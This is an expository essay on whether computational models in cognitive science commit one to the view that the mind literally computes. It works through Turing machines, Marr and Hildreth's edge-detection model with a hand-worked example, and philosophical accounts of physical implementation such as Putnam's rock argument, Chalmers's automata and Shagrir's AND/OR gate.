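# Computational models in cognitive science without the claim that the mind is a computation

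## Modelling the mind by computation and saying that it is one

Cognitive science studies how people and other animals perceive, remember, reason and navigate. Many of its explanations are computational models, which describe a system using functions, algorithms, automata or networks from mathematics and computer science. For example, a model of depth perception derives the distance of objects from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Many cognitive scientists and philosophers go further and hold that the brain itself carries out such derivations, in the same sense that a pocket calculator does sums. These views make up the computational theory of mind. The further step is easy to miss because the same words, such as "the brain computes depth", can describe both the model and the theory.

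### Functions, algorithms and Turing machines

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 2 and 3 with 5, and 10 and 4 with 14. The function determines which answer is right, but not how anyone gets it.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a function's output from its input. Piccinini (2003), in *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain*, lists the usual requirements. The instructions are finite in number and unambiguous, and each one determines the next step. Following them requires no intuition or guesswork, they stay the same for every input, and if the procedure ends, it ends with the correct output. School addition, with its columns and carried digits, meets these conditions. So does counting on, which adds 3 to 2 by starting at 2 and going up by one three times. Both are algorithms for the same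 function, so we can know which function a system computes without knowing how it computes it.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made the idea of an algorithm precise by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of instructions. Each instruction has the five parts that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists: the current state, the symbol read, the symbol written, the movement of the head and the next state. If strokes stand for numbers, so that 2 + 3 appears on the tape as ||+|||, five instructions are enough for addition:

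| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | plus sign | stroke | right | B |
| B | stroke | stroke | right | B |
| B | blank | blank | left | C |
| C | stroke | blank | left | stop |

The head starts at the leftmost stroke in state A. It passes over the first two strokes, replaces the plus sign with a stroke, moves past the last stroke, then steps back and erases it. After eight steps, five strokes remain. Nothing in the device understands addition, and the same table works for any two whole numbers.

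Turing argued that whatever a person can do with symbols by following rules with pencil and paper, some Turing machine can do too, and almost all later writers have agreed. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a coded copy of the other's table of instructions, an idea that programmable computers are based on.

A machine table is a mathematical object with no weight or location, while a cash register that adds is made of metal and plastic. Philosophers call the relation between the two "implementation", and they disagree about what it requires.

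### Three claims

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper written in 1993, distinguishes two theses. Computational explanation is the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. For the question whether the models can do without the theory, it helps to split things a little further, into three:

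- The modelling claim: computational models explain cognitive capacities. This is Chalmers's first thesis in a more modest form, since it does not require one framework for everything.
- The literal claim: the brain or mind really computes, and is not merely described by computational models.
- The sufficiency claim: having the right computational structure is enough for having a mind.

Defenders of the computational theory of mind mean literally that the mind is a computing system, not that it resembles one, which is why Michael Rescorla objects to the popular phrase "the computer metaphor" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Still, the claim is weaker than it may sound, because it does not require the brain to be a computer in the ordinary sense, which is programmable. Chalmers thinks it arguable whether the brain is programmable, and unimportant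 for cognitive science; what matters is that the brain implements certain complex computations. Nor does anyone suppose that the brain has a tape and a moving head. A computational theory can allow for the brain having limited memory, doing many things at once, and taking steps that may be partly random.

None of the three claims logically entails another, so any combination of accepting and rejecting them is consistent, though few people hold some of these combinations. Chalmers accepts all three because he thinks that a computation is an abstract description of how a system's parts interact, and that a mind depends on just that pattern of interaction. Someone else might accept only the first two, holding that the brain computes and that its computing explains how people recognise faces, but that a silicon system with the same structure might lack a mind because experience needs living tissue.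 Another person might accept only the third, holding that a machine could have a mind by virtue of its program while human brains have theirs in some other way. This position is consistent because a sufficient condition for a mind need not be a necessary one, a distinction that Müller (2009) also draws in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*.

One can even accept the literal claim and reject the modelling claim. Chalmers holds that every physical system, including a working stomach, implements some computation, but that this is not what makes the stomach's process digestion. A critic could similarly say that the brain computes, as everything does, but that its computing explains nothing about thought.

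The remaining position, and the one of most interest here, accepts the modelling claim but not the literal one. Someone who holds it may deny that the brain computes, or may only decline to assert that it does. Either way, whether the position is consistent depends on what "explain" means. If explaining a capacity computationally just means identifying a computation that the system performs, then anyone who accepts the modelling claim has already accepted the literal one. A defender therefore needs another account of how the models explain.

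### The weather and the brain

Forecasters use a program to compute tomorrow's temperatures and pressures from today's, but hardly anyone concludes that the atmosphere is computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists rocks, rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems among the things that scientists can model on computers without making them computing devices. The reason for using a computer is usually mathematical. Most of the equations that describe changing physical systems have no solution that anyone can write as a formula, as Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, so scientists use computers to approximate the solution numerically, one small step after another.

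Piccinini gave the contrast its standard form, first in a 2003 dissertation and then in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation* (Piccinini, 2007). In computational modelling, the model computes in order to generate descriptions of the system, but some property of the system itself, such as the way warm air rises, explains its behaviour. In computational explanation, a computation that the system performs explains its behaviour. The dissertation's example is a calculator. When someone presses the square-root key, then 5, then the equals sign, a number appears on the display because the calculator has computed a square root. An engineer could also simulate the calculator on a Turing machine, but only the calculator's own computation would explain the display.

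Piccinini uses the distinction to resolve an inconsistency. Philosophers have often said that everything is a Turing machine "under some description", but also that Turing machines compute and that some things, such as the solar system, do not. These three statements cannot all be true if "is a Turing machine" means the same thing throughout. In the first, it means only that a Turing machine can reproduce the thing's behaviour, more or less closely. That is true of a great many things, so it reveals nothing specific to minds.

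Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, starts from the observation that astronomers simulate the solar system without taking it to compute, whereas neuroscientists simulate the brain and also take the brain itself to compute. The difference is partly explained by what the models are for. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, notes that weather models often predict the weather without describing the internal processes that produce it, while models in cognitive science are generally meant to describe what goes on inside. Richmond quotes an early statement of this idea by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, who wrote that someone who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat does not yet understand the trick, and wants to know "how the rabbit got there". By that standard, a program that proves theorems explains human reasoning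 only if people reach their proofs by the same processes.

The line between predicting and describing a process is less sharp than this suggests. Many weather models do follow heat, moisture and wind through the atmosphere hour by hour, and Parker (2014), in *Simulation and understanding in the study of weather and climate*, treats simulation as a route to understanding as well as to forecasts. The difference is better put in terms of which parts of the model are supposed to have a counterpart in the world. In a weather model, the pressures and temperatures have counterparts, but the arithmetic that gets from one set of values to the next doesn't need one. In a model of depth vision, the steps are supposed to have counterparts too. Something in the brain first registers the difference between the two images, and something else then depends on it in the way the model specifies. This is a stronger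 commitment than forecasters make, but it may not amount to the literal claim that the mind is a computation. Richmond accepts that the models describe inner processes but thinks their explanations do not need that claim.

Not every computer model in neuroscience is based on the assumption that the brain computes. Networks of neurons, like the atmosphere, are complicated nonlinear systems, and Piccinini remarks that computational methods would be crucial for studying them whether or not they compute. The usefulness of computers in brain research is therefore poor evidence that the mind is literally a computation.

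A different argument from the weather is against the sufficiency claim: a simulated storm gets nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated mind to think. Chalmers replies that a hurricane needs wind and air by definition, whereas a mind needs only the right pattern of causes and effects, which a good enough simulation would actually have. This objection concerns what a simulation lacks, and even if Chalmers is right that a simulated mind would think, it does not follow that whatever scientists simulate is a computer.

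### How the theory arose

Turing's machines began as a contribution to mathematical logic. According to Piccinini, Turing scholars agree that the argument behind them was meant to cover only people calculating by rule, not all mental processes. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated neurons as simple logical switches, showed that networks of such switches could compute, and proposed that these computations explain mental activity. Theirs was the first theory of mind to use the modern notion of computation, though Piccinini considers its picture of the brain implausible even by the standards of its day. Hilary Putnam brought the comparison with Turing machines into philosophy in 1960, and by 1967 he was proposing that mental states are states of a machine whose transitions have probabilities attached. A creature made of different material could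 then share human mental states, provided its states were related to one another in the same way. In 1975 Jerry Fodor added the language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine as words do in sentences. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

From the 1980s, connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections, offered a rival account of what kind of computation the brain performs. The dispute remains open, and the encyclopedia entry *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes a cluster of positions with no single theory at its centre. Colombo calls the approach the main paradigm in cognitive science and also one of its most contentious. Its defenders still have to explain how to tell whether a physical system computes without counting walls and buckets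 of water as computers, and some critics think the approach is misguided from the start for living, embodied creatures. Colombo cites the achievements of artificial systems and the fruitfulness of computational modelling in psychology and neuroscience as support for the theory. Citing the second means inferring that the mind is literally a computation from the fruitfulness of modelling it as one.

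### Realism, instrumentalism and the question

Whether that inference is good depends partly on an older debate about scientific theories. Scientific realism is the view that a theory's success is good reason to think it at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting and organising observations, and that their success gives no reason to believe in unobservable things behind them. A realist will be inclined to infer from successful models that the brain computes. But a successful theory can contain parts that did not contribute to its success. Physicists, for example, kept much of the mathematics of caloric, the weightless fluid they had once taken heat to be, after they stopped believing in the fluid. An instrumentalist can easily reject the inference, but has trouble accepting the modelling claim, which is that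 the models explain as well as predict. Anyone who wants to keep computational explanations of how people see, navigate and reason, without inferring that the mind is a computation, would need a position between these two.

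## A worked case: how Marr's model finds edges in an image

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record how much light arrived at each point. The image at the back of the eye is similar, and neither marks where a table ends and the floor begins. In the late 1970s David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Ellen Hildreth worked out how a system could get from such a grid to a description of the edges in it, and they published the model as *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980). The model is simple enough to run by hand on a small example, and it includes specific proposals about nerve cells. Marr believed that the brain literally computes, and he took the visual system to be an information-processing machine that uses symbols to stand for things.

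### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explanations at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level, which Marr calls the computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr wrote that these conditions define addition, but taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also meets all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. Ruling this out takes a further condition, that raising one price by a penny raises the bill by a penny. The correction doesn't affect Marr's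 main point that facts about shopping, not about the machine, determine which function is right.

The second level covers the representation and the algorithm. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101, and each notation makes some operations easy and others hard. Multiplying in Roman numerals, for example, is laborious. The third level is the hardware. A child using a pencil may carry digits in the same way as a cash register using transistors.

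The levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr thought the top one mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Readers disagree about what belongs at the top level. The philosopher Frances Egan includes only the mathematical function, but Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, insist that it also includes the "why", which ties the function to the system's environment.

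### Blurring the image and finding the steepest change

Brightness changes across an image where a shadow falls on a surface, where the surface changes colour, or where one surface ends and another begins at a different distance or angle. Marr and Hildreth rely on the fact that each of these causes has a definite location. The visible world consists of things like creases, scratches and outlines, not ripples that spread across the whole scene.

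Intensity changes in an image come in many sizes. A jacket, for example, has a sharp outline, soft folds and a fine weave. The model therefore starts by blurring the image, replacing each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, and its width, σ, sets the scale of the blurring, which removes detail much finer than σ. Because the causes of intensity changes are local, the average should draw only on nearby points. It should also keep only a limited range of spatial frequencies, the rates at which brightness varies across the image. These requirements conflict, and only the Gaussian achieves the best possible compromise. A filter with a sharp cut-off in frequency, by contrast, surrounds every strong edge with ripples that correspond to nothing in the scene.

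The next step is to find where the blurred brightness changes fastest. On a walk up a hill, the steepest point is where the slope stops increasing and starts to decrease. The slope is the first derivative of the height, and the slope's rate of change is the second derivative, which is positive before the steepest point and negative after it. Marr and Hildreth call the place where the sign changes a zero-crossing. An image has slopes in every direction, so they use the Laplacian, written ∇², which adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives and gives the same result however one turns the picture. One filter can then replace several oriented ones, but where brightness varies very unevenly along an edge, the zero-crossing shifts to one side of the edge.

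Blurring an image and then taking the Laplacian gives the same result as applying one combined filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the filter. To get the output at a point, one multiplies each surrounding intensity by the filter's value, or weight, at that distance and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution, and its result on an image I is usually written ∇²G * I. The weights are negative within a distance of √2 σ from the centre and positive beyond it, so their graph looks like an upside-down Mexican hat. The weights sum to zero, so a patch of uniform brightness produces no output.

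### An example with eight numbers

Suppose that a row of intensities crosses from a dark region, where each is 10, into a bright one, where each is 50, and that the change comes after the fourth number. Smoothing replaces each number with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, treating the row as continuing unchanged beyond both ends. The fourth number becomes 10/4 + 10/2 + 50/4 = 20, and the fifth becomes 10/4 + 50/2 + 50/4 = 40. The second difference, which is the discrete counterpart of the second derivative, is the sum of a number's two neighbours minus twice the number itself. In the smoothed row, it is 10 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 10 at the fourth place and 20 + 50 − 2 × 40 = −10 at the fifth.

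| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes between the fourth and fifth places, where the edge is. A single filter with the weights 1/4, 0, −1/2, 0, 1/4 produces the same bottom row directly from the top row. At the fourth place, for instance, it gives 10/4 − 10/2 + 50/4 = 10. These weights are a crude one-dimensional version of the upside-down hat.

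If the light becomes twice as bright, every number doubles but the sign still changes at the same place. A fainter edge, from 10 to 20, produces 2.5 and −2.5 instead of 10 and −10, so the steepness of the crossing indicates the contrast.

Specks are more of a problem. In a row of 10s with a single 12, the second differences around the speck are 2, −4 and 2. Smoothing first reduces these swings to a quarter of the size, but the sign still changes on both sides of the speck. For this reason *Zero Crossing Detector*, a reference page on image processing, recommends treating the method as a feature detector rather than an edge detector.

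### From zero-crossings to edges

Marr made the same distinction. He wrote of the zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges" without a further argument, because an edge is partly a physical thing. He and Hildreth made that argument by comparing filters of different widths. Mathematically, a crossing in the output of a narrow filter need not coincide with one in the output of a much wider filter. But a single physical cause with a definite place will usually produce crossings at that place in both. Marr and Hildreth therefore assume that if crossings have the same position and orientation across a continuous range of filter sizes, one physical change is responsible for them. They call this the spatial coincidence assumption.

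Mismatches between the two filters are also informative. Two nearby crossings in the narrow filter that blur together in the wide one suggest a thin bar. Displaced crossings in the wide filter may mean that a soft shadow lies across a sharp change of colour. The assumption can fail, for example when the shadow lies exactly along the line where the colour changes, but Marr and Hildreth expected this to be rare.

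The final output is a list of symbols. One entry in the program's output describes an edge at position (104, 23) with orientation 120, contrast −25, length 25 and width 4. Other entries describe bars, blobs and the ends of lines. Marr called this list the raw primal sketch and hoped that it kept almost all the information in the image. A theorem that B. F. Logan proved in 1977 encouraged this hope. It shows that the zero-crossings of certain one-dimensional signals determine the entire signal, apart from its overall strength. But the theorem covers only signals whose frequencies span less than an octave. Images have two dimensions and the model's filters pass a wider range of frequencies, so Marr conceded that the theorem does not apply directly to vision.

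### The match with nerve cells

Retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's output to the brain. Each responds to light in one small patch of the image, its receptive field. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler reported that these fields are circular, with an opposing centre and surround. An on-centre cell fires more when light hits the centre and less when it hits the surround, and an off-centre cell does the reverse. In the 1960s physiologists found that a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one describes the fields well, at least for X cells, which keep responding while a stimulus lasts. When the widths are in a ratio of about 1 to 1.6, this difference is nearly identical to the Laplacian of a Gaussian with its sign reversed. Wilson and Bergen had estimated a ratio of 1 to 1.75 from experiments on how well people detect faint patterns.

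Marr and Hildreth proposed that X cells signal ∇²G * I. Since no cell can fire at a negative rate, on-centre cells would carry values of one sign and off-centre cells values of the other. In the row of eight numbers, off-centre cells would fire at places 3 and 4, on the dark side, and on-centre cells at places 5 and 6. A zero-crossing then lies wherever active cells of the two types are next to each other, so no cell has to register a zero. A later cell that fires only when both neighbours are active, like a logical AND gate, would detect the crossing. Two parallel rows of such neighbours would detect a stretch of edge at a particular orientation.

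They suggested that some of the simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to bars and edges at particular orientations, work in roughly this way. They argued against the alternative view that simple cells are linear filters that measure second derivatives. Three or four orientations would be enough for that, they said, while simple cells have about twelve, and something else would still have to find the zero-crossings. They acknowledged that their AND-gate model was incomplete, since it ignored these cells' sensitivity to the direction of movement, and that the real gates might be weaker than a pure AND.

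The main evidence for the retinal part of the model came from published recordings. Marr compared the filter's predicted responses to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar with traces from cells in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex. The shapes agree well, but Marr compared just a few traces by eye, and he and his colleagues had themselves identified the cells as X cells.

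The evidence supported the gates less well. Hochstein and Spitzer (1984), in *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?*, found receptive fields in the cortex with the spatial layout that the theory requires, but the way these fields added up their inputs suggested filters rather than gates that detect the crossings.

Later work also suggested that the retina is less uniform than it had seemed. According to *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates*, ganglion cells form about 20 to 30 channels for different features, including movement, colour and, in some species, orientation. In those species, the visual system may therefore respond selectively to orientation before any signal reaches the cortex.

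Even for ordinary centre-surround cells, a single linear filter is only an approximation. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) recorded from the retinas of marmosets, which are small monkeys, while showing photographs that moved as they would with the animal's eye movements. A linear filter averages fine black and white stripes inside its centre to grey, so it hardly responds to them. Many real cells do respond, because they add up the outputs of smaller subunits, which do not simply cancel. Models with one linear filter per cell failed to reproduce how fine contrast made neighbouring cells fire together.

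Marr explained centre-surround fields as a means of finding intensity changes, but the efficient coding hypothesis gives a different reason for much the same filter. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so reporting each separately wastes capacity, and subtracting the surround from the centre removes the repetition. In the same experiment, Karamanlis and colleagues found that one common type of ganglion cell removes most of the repetition, as the hypothesis predicts, while another removes almost none. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that surrounds grow stronger when marmoset cells respond to natural films instead of random flicker, but that efficient coding explains this only in part. A mathematical model can therefore describe a cell's response well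 without explaining what the response is for.

### Four points in three pictures

A result by Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and later colleague, separates the task from the brain more cleanly. When an object turns, its flat image changes, and people often see its solid shape from the movement alone. Ullman asked how much information the images contain. Longuet-Higgins (1991) states the answer in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*. If four points are rigidly arranged and do not all lie in one plane, three views determine their arrangement in space and the relative directions of the views, except that a mirror image in depth fits equally well. The views are orthographic, meaning that each point is projected straight onto the picture, as happens approximately when the object is far away.

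The theorem proves that the solution is unique, and counting unknowns and measurements makes this plausible. If one point is the origin, the other three have nine unknown coordinates, and the second and third views add three unknown angles each, for a total of fifteen. Three views of these three points give eighteen measurements. With only three points, including the origin, there would be twelve measurements for twelve unknowns, which can leave several arrangements possible.

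The theorem holds for a camera, an insect or a person. It shows that a system that can match points from one view to the next, and can rely on the object being rigid, needs nothing else to recover the shape, although no system can tell the shape from its mirror image with these data alone. The evidence on whether people use rigidity in this way is mixed. Observers see a rigid solid shape in some displays of only three moving points, for which the theorem offers no guarantee, and they get a poor impression of depth from rigid objects that move jerkily. These observations don't affect the theorem's truth, but they count against taking it as a full account of human vision.

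### What later vision science dropped

Finding edges was only the first stage of Marr's programme. He proposed that the visual system uses the primal sketch to build a description of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position, which he called the 2½-D sketch. From that, it builds a three-dimensional model of each object that stays the same from every viewpoint. Ullman reviewed what became of the programme in a foreword to the 2010 reissue of Marr's book. Later studies challenged the central role of the three-dimensional models, and computer vision researchers turned to methods that store how objects look in images. The neural networks that followed learn their filters from examples. The primary visual cortex is also less independent than Marr supposed, because signals from higher areas affect what it does. Ullman did not think the three-dimensional models were simply a mistake, and he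 expected human vision to turn out to use both three-dimensional and image-based descriptions.

Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, goes further and rejects Marr's goal. Marr began with the plain man's view that to see is to know what is where by looking. Edelman argues that this view assumes a scene contains a definite set of things for vision to identify. That may be true of a laboratory display of three blocks, but a natural scene has no single correct list of objects, because where one object stops and another starts depends partly on who is looking and what for. When people mark out the objects in a photograph for a computer-vision database, each person produces a different description.

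Edelman also objects that a complete reconstruction would be of little use. A list of the position, orientation and reflectance of every surface patch would be as hard to interpret as the original grid of intensities, and even a list of named objects would not help someone looking for "something to swat a fly with". Edelman proposes that vision instead picks out opportunities for action, mostly by registering how the present scene resembles earlier ones.

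The argument about lists is strong against the idea that vision should deliver one inventory of objects, but weaker against the earlier stages of Marr's model. Two people may disagree about whether a handle is a separate object from its mug and still agree about where the image gets darker and how far away the handle is. Edelman also keeps much of Marr's approach, including the levels of analysis and the requirement to explain why a system computes what it does. He rejects Marr's account of what vision is for, but accepts the literal claim that vision is inherently computational.

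### The task, the cells and the nature of vision

Parts of the edge model are about the task. It is a mathematical fact that a step in brightness produces a change of sign. The claim that coinciding changes of sign usually have a single physical cause is about surfaces and light. One could test it with a camera, but no recording from a nerve cell could refute it.

Recordings can confirm or correct the claim that X cells signal ∇²G * I. Even where the claim is accurate, it means only that the cells' firing rates follow a certain weighted sum of intensities. A lens slightly out of focus also produces weighted averages of neighbouring intensities, and few people would say that the lens computes. The formula doesn't specify what computing requires, so it can't be used to decide whether a ganglion cell computes any more than the lens does.

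Marr thought that seeing is building symbolic descriptions of the world from images. The list of edges with their positions and contrasts is such a description, and Marr and Hildreth's program produced one. But the recordings from the eye and the cortex show firing rates. Someone could accept the filter and the explanation of why it helps find edges, and still doubt that the brain contains anything like the entries in that list.

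## When a physical system counts as computing

If a retinal ganglion cell computes and an out-of-focus lens does not, the cell must do something the lens doesn't. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what that could be, and so of what it takes to implement a computation.

### Pairing states with steps

On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if someone can pair its successive states with the computation's steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this "simple mapping account" to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. The account works well for a calculator. When someone adds 5 and 7, the calculator passes through one state that we pair with 5 and another with 7, then ends in a state that we pair with 12.

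But Richmond shows that a rock can add 5 and 7 in the same way. Over the last three seconds of the rock's existence, we can pair its state in the first second with 5, in the next with 7 and in the last with 12. If the rock's next sum includes another 5, we can pair 5 with "the state at second 1 or second 4". This works for anything that has been in at least three different states, and dividing time more finely allows longer computations.

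In 1988 Putnam turned this point against the computational theory of mind, which he had helped to found. Chalmers sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract device with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose that one alternates between states A and B, and that we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam held that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. The rock's states during the seven minutes, s1 to s7, therefore do not overlap. Let a mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let b mean "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires.

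The same argument applies to any automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam argued that any system with the right outward behaviour also counts as having the right internal states. Having a certain inner organisation would then just mean behaving in a certain way. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a less detailed argument. He wrote that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems and that it is not part of physics.

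These arguments make up the triviality problem. On the simple mapping account the brain certainly computes, so they do not show that the literal claim is false. But Richmond points out that they would ruin computational explanation in two ways. First, rival models would no longer conflict. For example, one model of colour vision has the brain contrast the signals from different types of cone cell, while another has it add them. If the brain trivially does both, evidence for one model is no evidence against the other. Second, computation would no longer distinguish brains from rocks. If rocks compute addition too, the fact that a child's brain does so can't explain why the child can do sums and a rock can't.

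### Chalmers: the parts must cause the right changes

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock merely happened to pass through a suitable series of states. An automaton's table specifies what follows each state, including states that never occur in a particular run, and an implementation has to match the whole table reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun. Someone could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1 and call the rock a device that alternates between two values. But the sun drives that sequence, so if the rock were at the first of those temperatures in the evening, it might cool instead.

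Reliability alone isn't enough for a system to count as computing, as Chalmers also shows. An object reliably implements every automaton that has no inputs if it contains a "clock", meaning any part that dependably runs through a series of states, and a "dial", meaning any part that stays in whatever state one puts it in. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial. Considering only automata with inputs helps, but doesn't solve the problem. For example, one machine might output zero whatever it receives, while another works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and a memory of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second, although it does no arithmetic.

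Chalmers concluded that the trouble lay in the automata, whose states have no internal structure. He therefore introduced combinatorial-state automata. A state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with a finite number of possible values, rather like the cells on a Turing machine's tape. For each component, a rule specifies how its next value depends on the current values of the components and on the inputs. Further rules specify the outputs. A physical system implements the automaton if it meets these conditions:

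- The system's internal state divides into parts, one for each component, and each part occupies its own region.
- The states of each part correspond to values of its component, and the system's inputs and outputs correspond to those of the automaton.
- For every transition in the automaton's table, if the system were in a corresponding combination of states and inputs, this would cause it to enter the corresponding next state and produce the corresponding output.

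A rock has many parts, but they don't affect one another in the pattern that a complex automaton requires. A system could wrongly qualify as implementing one only if every part kept a record of what all the parts had been doing. With three parts, these records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers still wanted to exclude such systems in principle, but left open how to do it. He also suspected that requiring the parts to occupy separate regions was too strict, because computers with virtual memory move their data from place to place.

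The main difficulty with using this account in cognitive science is that everything still implements some automaton, if only one with a single state. Chalmers accepts this because very few objects implement any given complex automaton. But then saying that the brain literally computes tells us almost nothing until someone specifies the automaton, which cognitive scientists seldom do. Egan (2012) objects in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* that Marr's filter is a mathematical function with little or no combinatorial structure. To rule out deviant implementations, Egan looks to how the brain uses the function's results.

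*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) presents a newer version of the causal account. It replaces the matching of states with a relation between causal models, which specify how changing one variable would change others. On this account, a system implements a computation if the computation's causal model is a suitable simplification of the system's own, after a permitted translation into other variables. Whether a system counts as implementing a computation therefore depends on which translations are permitted. One might, for example, permit only those that preserve what the system's states represent.

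### Piccinini and Miłkowski: the system must have the function of computing

According to the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski have both developed, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts work together to perform a certain function. In Piccinini's version, the function is to process "vehicles", such as strings of digits or continuously varying voltages, according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between portions of the vehicles, not on what they are made of, so gears and transistors can carry out the same computation. On this account, a rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions, and a stomach doesn't compute because its parts' functions depend on the chemistry of food.

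The mechanistic account allows for mistakes because it appeals to a system's function, or what the system is supposed to do. If a faulty calculator displays 13 for 5 + 7, it has miscomputed on this account because it is supposed to add. On the causal account, it has correctly computed some other mathematical function.

It is hard to explain how a brain could have the function of computing. Nobody designed it, so its functions presumably come from natural selection, which favours particular physical effects, such as a muscle contracting in time. But a computation is defined without reference to physical details. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, argues that this tension threatens to rule out functions to compute. Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, doubts that medium independence distinguishes computing systems, since systems at every scale have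 medium-independent properties.

### Shagrir: the states must represent something

Oron Shagrir defends a semantic account, on which a system computes only if its states have content, meaning they are about something. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of his 2022 book, *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir accepts implementation in Chalmers's sense as a necessary condition for computing. But he denies that implementation settles which function a system computes.

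The argument for this uses a logic gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. In Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the gate goes by the name S, and its voltages can be high or low. The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. Engineers can let high stand for 1 and low for 0, or the reverse:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 | With low as 1 |
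|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. If low counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. The circuit is the same in both cases, and so is everything it would do under other conditions. Its causal structure, however finely described, therefore does not determine which of the two functions it computes.

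Shagrir then connects the gate to a mechanical arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one set-up, a high input stands for pressure on that side, and a high output stands for pressure on at least one side. In the other, a low input stands for pressure on that side, and a low output stands for pressure on both sides. Suppose each arm closes when its output signals pressure. The first arm closes when something touches either side, which we explain by saying that the gate computes OR. The second closes only when something touches both sides, which we explain by saying that the gate computes AND. Both arms contain the same gate, so something outside the gate must determine which function it computes. Shagrir proposes that this depends on what the voltages represent.

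A problem with the semantic account is that content is at least as hard to explain as computation. Philosophers don't agree on what makes a brain state about one thing and not another. They also don't agree on which ways of handling representations are computations, though few would include painting a picture. Computer scientists and mathematicians, moreover, define computation without mentioning content. A Turing machine that adds strokes goes through the same steps whether the strokes stand for sheep, days or nothing.

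### Is the difference between AND and OR a real one?

Some defenders of the mechanistic account accept that the gate computes neither AND nor OR. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, argues that to identify a computation we need only distinguish the types of digit, here two voltages, and describe how the device processes them. Calling one of them 1 is a convenience for people. Dewhurst adds that identifying computations by their content would make them depend on observers. A vending machine built for American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, shape and weight, and nothing inside the machine determines which of the two it has detected. A drawback of this view is that a chess program and a stock-market program with the same internal structure would perform the same computation, whatever their users thought the programs were doing.

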